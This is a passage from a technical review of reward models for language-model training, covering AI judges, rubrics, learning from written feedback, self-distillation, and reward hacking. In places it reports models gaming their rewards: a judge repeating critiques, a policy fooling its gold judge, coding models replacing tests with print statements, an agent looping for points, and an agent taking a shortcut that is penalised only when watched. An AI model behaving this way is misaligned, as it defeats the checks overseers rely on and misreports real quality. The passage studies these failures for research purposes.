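The judge soon learned to exploit the bonus. When the overlap measured only how many of the human points appeared in the critique, the judge listed as many criticisms as it could. Penalising irrelevant points as well stopped this for a while, but later in training the judge began to repeat identical critiques. Its critique reward rose, but its answers became very long and its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

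With these precautions, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 per cent for a judge trained the same way without the critique reward. (The published average of 64.8 does not match the scores published for the individual benchmarks.) The difference was larger in policy training. Averaged over four language models acting as evaluators, a policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52.3 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the outcome-only judge and lost 39.4 per cent. It also wrote shorter answers, so the evaluators' usual preference for longer ones doesn't explain the result.

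### Judging one principle at a time

RLBFF, a method from Nvidia, replaces the question "Which answer is better?" with yes-or-no questions about specific principles, such as clarity or accuracy. The principles come from written feedback on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model lists the principles each annotator mentioned, quotes the feedback that supports them, and records whether the answer met them. The developers kept a principle only if all the annotators of an answer had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging duplicates.

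They trained two reward models on these data. The fast one answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, and the other reasons first. Both use the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the reward. The table compares them with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model can recognise the correct answer, while PrincipleBench also covers qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

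| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Yes or no, immediate | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Yes or no, after reasoning | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% | over 10 seconds |

Reasoning made the reward model better at judging correctness but worse at judging the other qualities. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give correctness too much weight because their earlier training rewarded it. But the fast model started from Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model from Qwen3-32B, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

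The results also depend on choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. The fast model's JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9 per cent when "accuracy of information" was the only principle. The principle used for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", an odd choice that may reflect tuning to the benchmark.

Training Qwen3-32B with the reasoning judge raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 44.0 to 55.6 per cent, while training it with the Bradley–Terry model raised the score to 47.5 per cent. This shows that the whole recipe works, but not whether the reasoning or the principles caused the gain. The fast model was used to train a different policy, Llama-3.3-70B, whose score rose from 5.7 to 11.9 per cent. That gain isn't comparable with Qwen3-32B's, because Llama-3.3-70B started much weaker.

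### Rewards from rankings

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, make a closer comparison by training scalar and generative reward models from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 preferences. The generative models were clearly better at ranking pairs of answers. But most of that advantage disappeared in policy training when the reward was the probability of the preferred token. Their explanation is that reasoning pushes the probability to extremes, and that the judge's confidence is a poor measure of how much better one answer is.

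RRC uses only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares each prompt's rollouts with one another, and a rollout's reward is its number of wins. In the other, the judge compares every rollout with a fixed set of "anchor" answers from a reference model, and the reward is the number of anchors the rollout beats. Either version can take a majority vote over several judgments of each pair. The first version resolves circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, by overruling the verdicts with the least support.

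The table gives results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering and was trained with reward models of the same size. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, language models compare the policy's answers with those of a baseline.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
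| Judge, token probability | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Judge, wins over other rollouts | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| Judge, wins over anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| Judge, wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

The generative models also learned from human explanations of the preferences, which the scalar models didn't see, so part of the generative models' lead may come from better data. The main comparison also doesn't test how well the scalar model does when the program converts its scores to ranks. That test would be useful because coarser scores sometimes helped in the experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues.

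Ranks discard the size of the differences between answers. Four rollouts in a consistent order always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the best is much better than the worst or only barely better. GRPO then gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the order is mostly noise. Anchors preserve more information, because two similar rollouts will usually beat the same anchors and get the same reward. This may be one reason anchors worked slightly better.

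Anchors, which Wang and colleagues present as a way to save computation, do so only when there are very few of them. Comparing 16 rollouts with eight anchors takes 128 judgments, more than the 120 needed to compare every pair of rollouts. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the judge compares each of 16 rollouts only with its neighbours in a ring, which takes 16 judgments. Every rollout appears once in first position and once in second. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore give each rollout one win, and its bias would cancel out. However, each rollout's reward depends on only two comparisons.

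### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Two studies compare judges that reason with judges that don't, and reach opposite conclusions. Both use a large language model as a "gold" judge in place of people. They train smaller judges to imitate its preferences, use those judges to train policies, and then have the gold judge evaluate the policies.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge for general instructions. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned nearly perfect rewards from those judges, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving on the gold judge's scores.

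A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict whether policies trained with that judge would exploit it. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics scored 89.7, but policies still exploited it. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning scored only 85.9, yet policies trained with it got high scores from the gold judge. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning on only the gold judge's scores failed in the same way as the non-reasoning ones.

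However, the Llama policy with the best results had learned to write text that fooled the gold judge. The high gold scores therefore do not mean the answers were good, and the experiment can't show that reasoning judges produce better policies.

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories as their gold judge. It agreed with those votes 79 per cent of the time and gave its verdicts without reasoning. Each policy wrote pairs of stories, and each update made the story preferred by the training judge more likely relative to the other. Reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered immediately, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. At their peaks, the policies they trained led by an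 average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about two comparisons in three.

Training the judge further could also make the policy worse. A reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent accuracy.

In both studies, the judges that did better were the kind that most resembled the gold judge. The reasoning judges in the first study had copied a reasoning model's thoughts, and the immediate judges in the second had the same format as their gold judge. Judges that share the gold judge's blind spots could do better without improving the answers. Consistent with this, when Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the stories from policies trained by immediate judges only 42 times. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently,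 one by imitation and the other by GRPO, which makes the effect of reasoning harder to isolate.

Judge size had a clearer effect in the creative-writing experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges that answered immediately were more useful the larger they were, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

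r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection. The table applies the rubric to two imagined answers, one that calculates the full dose and recommends all of it, and one that recommends the safer dose without showing a calculation.

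| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safer dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
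| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The rubric ranks the answers correctly, but a recommendation of five times the reference dose still earns about a third of the maximum reward.

The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. A dangerous error can then outweigh everything else, but the developer can no longer see how the judge combined the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way.

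They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The trained policies scored as follows:

- 23.9 per cent when the judge rated answers without a rubric or reference answer
- 31.7 per cent when it compared them with a reference answer
- 32.0 per cent with model-written rubrics based on the prompt alone
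- 35.9 per cent with model-written rubrics based on a reference answer
- 34.8 per cent with the physicians' rubrics

Expert knowledge evidently matters more than who writes the rubric. Rubrics written for each question did better than one generic set of criteria for all questions. Weighting the criteria by importance mattered little. In a separate test, rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8 per cent, and the full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent.

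HealthBench is a favourable test for this method, because it also scores answers with rubrics. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main medical results. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, provides more independent evidence, but the relative improvement over ratings without a rubric was at most 7 per cent there.

Later methods try to make rubrics more reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models write separate rubrics, and another model merges them, keeping only the criteria that appear in most of them. The reference answer must meet every essential criterion, so a criterion it fails is probably wrong. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the judge the passage the question is based on, while the policy gets only the question, so the judge can check facts against the passage instead of relying on memory.

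Rubrics are better at listing what an answer should contain than what it should leave out. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2 per cent of the criteria in its own rubrics reward including something and 8.6 per cent reward leaving something out. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are more balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent.

### Judges that look things up

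A judge can't reliably assess a long factual answer if it doesn't know the facts. OpenReward, a judge developed by Hu and colleagues, can call search tools before choosing between two answers. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for the right verdict and adding a bonus for suitable tool calls only when the verdict was right.

A language model produced 27,000 training pairs without human labels by answering each question twice, once with a source document and once without it. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. On new pairs made the same way, a 7-billion-parameter OpenReward judge was right 91.3 per cent of the time. RM-R1 was right 54.2 per cent of the time, or 68.0 per cent after further training on the 27,000 pairs.

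These labels show which answer was written with access to a document, which is not always the better answer. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools agreed with the labels only 33 per cent of the time, well below chance, so its preference for the other answer may have been systematic. On two existing benchmarks with different kinds of data, OpenReward averaged 78.5 per cent, and RRM, a judge that has no tools and was trained on 15 times as many examples, averaged 78.1. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to select training data for other models and did not test it as a reward during reinforcement learning.

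### The price of a written judgment

Writing judgments can take as much compute as generating the rollouts they assess. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy. As their 8-billion-parameter judge's average reasoning grew from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens, its agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. Each gain required about five times as much text. Comparing answers in pairs made policy training about six times slower than scoring them individually. For RLBFF, training the reasoning judge took 512 node-hours, compared with 24 for the fast model.

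Having the reward model write out its judgment is easiest to justify when the judgment requires working something out, or when the criteria change from prompt to prompt in ways a fixed scorer can't handle. But flexible criteria don't always require written reasoning. RLBFF's fast model also accepts any principle, and it did better than RLBFF's reasoning model on PrincipleBench.

A reward model that writes out its reasoning can also be used to train a fast scorer that skips this step. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for image generation. A 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about a picture and then assigns a probability to each possible score. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to predict those probabilities directly from the picture and prompt. The student matched human preferences 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for the teacher.

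## Can a model learn from written feedback without turning it into a score?

When a judge writes out its reasons, the policy update still uses only the number at the end. The details in error messages are also lost. If a program crashes with "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", followed by the line number and the input that caused the crash, the message shows what went wrong and where, but a verifier reduces it to a 0.

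A model can learn from written feedback more directly by revising its answer and training on the revision, learning to predict the feedback, or re-scoring its original answer token by token after reading the feedback. A developer can also use the feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the weights. Methods that update the weights have often beaten GRPO, but in many of the comparisons they had information that GRPO didn't.

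### Training on a revised answer

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. It still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions. They then showed the model its wrong answers and asked it to try again. When they told it only that the answer was wrong, it solved 7 per cent of these questions. Also giving it the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique from another model, it solved 55 per cent.

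Their training method asks for revisions only when every attempt at a question fails. It adds some revisions to the group of attempts, preferring correct ones, and computes advantages from the average reward of the enlarged group. The update makes a successful revision more likely as a response to the question without the critique, because users won't supply one. It also gives extra weight to tokens the model would otherwise rarely write. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

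| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

All the methods used the same 4,000 questions, but only the last two used extra computation for revisions. A stronger critic doesn't seem essential, since Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 per cent when it wrote its own critiques.

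The contribution of the text itself is harder to measure. Adding one random revision per question raised the smaller model's average from 42.7 to 43.3 per cent, and choosing better revisions raised it to 44.0. Giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added the remaining 3.1 points. About 70 per cent of that gain came from AMC23, where the model solved seven more of the 40 problems.

### Predicting the critique

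Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also train on revisions but use a different baseline. If a critique is so helpful that all eight revisions succeed, subtracting their own average reward gives each revision an advantage of zero. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. If two of the eight first attempts were right, each successful revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

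Their second method trains the model to write the critique itself. Alongside the usual reward, training minimises

−log π(critique | question, answer)

Schulman's one-bit limit doesn't cover this kind of training, in which the model also learns to predict its environment's responses.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives results for the model's first attempt, without feedback. In "GRPO, two attempts", the model read the critique, tried again and earned rewards for both attempts.

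| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so ordinary GRPO is an unequal comparison. GRPO with two attempts is a fairer one because it used the same critic. It mostly taught the model to use critiques and did little for its first attempts, although it reached 95 per cent on a third kind of puzzle. The content of the critiques also mattered, since training on revisions worked less well when the critic's text was replaced by a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct.

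The very large gains are on puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. On MATH, the two methods beat ordinary GRPO by 2 to 8 points, depending on the method and the training set.

### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt optimisation uses written feedback without changing any weights, so it also works for models whose weights the developer can't access. A language model reads what went wrong, proposes a new prompt, and keeps it if the results improve.

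Song and colleagues tested one such method, Feedback Descent, which chooses between versions by comparing them in pairs. It barely changed accuracy on the puzzles and raised accuracy on MATH from 37.6 to 41.5 per cent, a much smaller gain than GRPO's. But it raised the score for story writing from 4.2 to 8.3, well above GRPO's 6.8. A critique can describe what a good story needs, but better instructions may not help an 8-billion-parameter model reason reliably through many steps. These results come from one comparison, by researchers who were proposing a rival method. A 2025 paper on GEPA, another prompt optimiser, also reported that rewriting prompts can outperform reinforcement learning.

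### One model as student and teacher

Self-distillation resembles on-policy distillation from a stronger model, except that the teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt. Researchers call this text privileged information, because the student doesn't see it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works in four steps:

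1. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x.
2. The program collects feedback f, which may be an error message, a successful attempt at the same problem, or both.
3. The same model reads the prompt and the feedback, followed by its original answer, and the program records the probability of each token. The model writes nothing new.
4. Each token's reward is the change in its log-probability:

rₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, earlier text) − log π(yₜ | x, earlier text)

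In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the mistake is the "+ 1". With made-up probabilities, the rewards might look like this.

| Token | Probability before feedback | Probability after feedback | Reward |
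|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| + | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

The feedback doesn't mention the "+ 1", so the model has to work out the connection. SDPO also compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position, including ones the model didn't write. If the feedback raised the probability of a closing bracket after "n" from 0.04 to 0.88, the bracket would get a reward of +3.09.

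The teacher has to change more slowly than the student. When the two shared the same weights throughout, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1 per cent. Accuracy reached 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher and about 50 per cent with slowly updated teachers.

### Comparisons with GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues trained with SDPO and GRPO for five hours each on the same hardware. The tasks were answering undergraduate science questions and choosing the right call to a software tool. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached in that time.

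| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO did better in seven of the ten comparisons, though the difference was large only in chemistry. These tasks provided no error messages, and the only feedback was another of the model's own attempts that the verifier had accepted. Both methods therefore learned from the same kind of marks, so richer feedback can't explain SDPO's lead. Like GRPO, this version needs at least one success per group.

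SDPO with error messages reached 48.8 per cent accuracy on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO and 27.9 per cent before training. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many rollouts. Training on the teacher's successful revisions reached only 42.7 per cent and required twice as many generated answers as SDPO. The models were tested on the same 131 problems they trained on, with half the unit tests held back, so these results are better evidence of fast learning than of skill on new problems. In a separate comparison on this benchmark, *TISD* (2026) also found SDPO ahead, by 5 to 12 points on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

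Error messages make the biggest difference when every attempt fails, because a pass-or-fail reward can't improve on repeated sampling before the first success. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine problems that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for repeated sampling and 36 per cent for a conversation in which the model kept reading its feedback. The nine included only problems that at least one of the methods had solved.

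In mathematics, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher a complete reference solution. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, using each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

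The final results are nearly equal, but self-distillation needed 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens in the 4-billion-parameter experiment. It used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,384 tokens each. The comparison was also unequal because self-distillation used full reference solutions written by a stronger model, whereas GRPO used only their final answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that the student's and teacher's prompts had different formats, so some of the token rewards may reflect formatting instead of mathematics.

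Small models benefit less, presumably because they are worse at using the extra text. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO on programming.

### Where the strongest disagreement falls

In the Python example, the largest penalty falls on the mistake, but *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, an analysis presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that this is unusual. It located the token in each program where the teacher and student disagreed most. In 45 to 71 per cent of cases, this token was unrelated to the code's logic and was often part of a comment. It was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 per cent of cases.

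*TISD* reports similar measurements on failed answers to LiveCodeBench problems. The token with the strongest disagreement accounted for 9 to 20 per cent of an answer's total divergence. Replacing only that token with the teacher's choice fixed at most 1.7 per cent of failures.

The teacher's token can still affect the rest of the program. When Qwen3-8B rewrote everything after that token, it succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time if it had to use the teacher's token and 1.7 per cent if it kept its own original token. A comment such as "sort the intervals first" could have this effect, because it commits the model to a different approach. The difference almost disappeared in smaller models. When the teacher wrote the rest of the program, only 13.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, so the teacher often couldn't solve the problem either.

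*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* concludes that SDPO may beat GRPO more by steering the model towards better continuations than by correcting its mistakes. But most of the divergence lies outside the strongest token, and the analysis provides little evidence on whether the rewards for the other tokens are useful.

### A solution doesn't point to the mistake

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a text in the teacher's prompt changed the teacher's predictions just after known mistakes in answers to logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems. It compares this change with its normal variation after correct sentences in the same answer. The table gives the ranges for Qwen3-1.7B over three sets of problems.

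| Text the teacher reads | Size of reaction to the mistake | Change in log-probability of the student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Its own critique | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |

A useful teacher would have a positive number in the first column and a negative one in the second. With the reference solution, both numbers are close to zero. Averaged over whole answers, the signal couldn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

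Both critics, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-1.7B, had read the same reference solution as the teacher. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires searching for it by comparing two chains of reasoning, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while scoring fixed text. Their evidence is strongest for capable critics. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage near a real mistake in about 60 per cent of wrong answers, compared with about 20 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B.

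However, rewards that miss a model's mistakes can still improve it. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. Accuracy was 50.9 per cent with GRPO alone, 56.4 per cent when they added token rewards based on critiques, 56.7 per cent when they added token rewards based on reference solutions, and 60.6 per cent with both. The runs were short and used only one kind of puzzle.

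The software company Cursor avoids the search by placing the feedback where it applies. According to *Composer 2.5*, the company's description of its programming model, Cursor inserts a short hint during training at the point in a run where the model could have done better, such as just before a bad tool call. The model's predictions with the hint then become the training target for that message, while the rest of training uses ordinary rewards.

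### More scores from the same information

These results weaken the claim that a denser reward is more informative. In self-distillation, the only outside information is the feedback, no matter how many token rewards the program computes from it. If the feedback is only the word "incorrect", a thousand token rewards together still carry at most one bit of outside information.

Hübotter and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of denser rewards by averaging SDPO's token rewards into one number per answer. This version still beat GRPO on programming, which suggests that the text helped even without denser rewards. Giving each token its own reward worked better, and giving rewards to many possible tokens at each position worked best. Denser rewards can therefore help a model use the information it gets, even when few of them fall on actual mistakes.

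Some of the token rewards have little to do with the feedback. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) found that much of the signal in mathematics came from the wording of the teacher's prompt, and that wrong solutions could replace right ones. The model that wrote the wrong solutions had solved each of those problems at least once, so many of them were probably nearly right.

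### When the teacher knows too much

A teacher model that has just read the solution has little uncertainty to express, so self-distillation can train the student not to express uncertainty either. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the divergence between student and teacher was up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm" and also well above average at "Wait" and "Maybe".

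In Hübotter and colleagues' science experiments this looked like an advantage, because SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's and usually more accurate. In harder mathematics, a student that never checks its work can do much worse. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base's score fell to zero within 20 steps of SDPO. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites relative losses of up to 17 per cent in models that already reason at length. Critiques may do less harm. In Maniparambil and colleagues' tests, critiques made words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after mistakes, while reference solutions did not.

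The evidence is mixed on whether SDPO causes more forgetting than GRPO. After training on programming, Hübotter and colleagues' model averaged 42.4 per cent on unrelated tests with SDPO and 41.8 per cent with GRPO, down from 43.5 per cent before. But *Denser ≠ Better* found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO when training moved from one task to the next, and that it sometimes collapsed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that using the model's own correct answers as feedback makes its attempts more alike, so extra attempts at a problem help less.

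One remedy is to use self-distillation only where GRPO's signal is least specific. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) trains on correct answers with GRPO, and on wrong answers with SDPO if the teacher has feedback to use.

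## How does the form of the reward affect reward hacking?

Policies trained on process reward models padded their answers with empty steps or gave up on the problem. Those rewards were both dense and learned, so these cases don't show that density caused the hacking. A learned reward is a trained model's prediction, which can be wrong, while an exact reward is computed by a program from a fixed rule, such as a test suite or a points table. Either kind can be dense or sparse, and policies have hacked all four combinations.

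| | Sparse: one score per answer | Dense: a score at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Coding models that could edit their own tests replaced the checks with print statements | An agent paid for each arrow tile it crossed on a race track stepped back and forth over one tile |
| Learned | A model trained on readers' preferences put the word "galactic" in almost every story | A process reward model gave a perfect score to an answer with one introductory sentence and no solution |

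Models can therefore hack sparse rewards and rewards that aren't learned. In each case the reward gave a high score to something its designers didn't want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes this to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

The form and frequency of a reward both affect how hacking happens. A learned reward makes errors on many kinds of text, and reinforcement learning keeps producing new kinds that it scores incorrectly. An exact rule usually has fewer gaps, and they don't change until someone fixes them. Frequency matters most when a policy can collect the same reward many times in one rollout.

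### Getting paid for going nowhere

The race track comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which turns a set of simple grid worlds into text for language models. The track's rule rewards the agent each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures progress around the track.

After GRPO training, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters received a reward of about +22 per episode, but their hidden score was near zero. This gap between reward and hidden score was absent before training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and received about +24, with a hidden score of 48. The reward rule gave almost as much for the loop as for the race, similar to how summed step scores rewarded padding. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted as much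 for stepping back as it had added for stepping forward.

This case is weaker evidence against density than it looks, because GRPO added up each episode's rewards and gave every action the same advantage. Çağatan and Zhao tried assigning credit more finely in two other grids, by comparing different actions taken from the same position, but it made no difference. In one of these grids, the agent can take a dangerous shortcut and loses points for it only when a supervisor is present. The policy settled on the shortcut before it had tried the safe route, so the method had no alternative to compare with the shortcut. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this.

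### How far can a policy follow a learned reward?

The best-known measurements of reward hacking concern a learned reward given once per answer. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout training. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and recorded the gold model's scores for those answers.

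The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves were

choosing the best of n answers: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

α determines the early gain, and β determines the losses that later exceed it. The second curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero, the quality of the untrained policy, at about 2.7 times that distance. The small model's score kept rising well after the gold score had started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the first formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

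Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance, so it achieved no more than stopping training early would have, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this may depend on their settings.

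The fall in quality requires a worse kind of error than random noise, such as a feature that the reward model overrates and the policy can produce at will. Suppose the reward model's score were just true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with equal variance. Each extra point of score would then bring half a point of quality on average, so more training would raise quality more slowly than the score but would never lower it.

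*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The 2022 study had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

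σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

- σ is the spread of true quality among answers.
- K is the KL divergence from the starting model.
- M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

By this formula, adding data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40 per cent. A developer should let K grow only as fast as log M, because moving the policy further than that can't raise the limit.

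In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Aouad and colleagues tested only selection and reweighting of existing answers, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds for a policy in training.

### Writing penalties while the policy trains

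If a policy keeps finding new errors in a learned reward, one response is to look for them during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dynalize.

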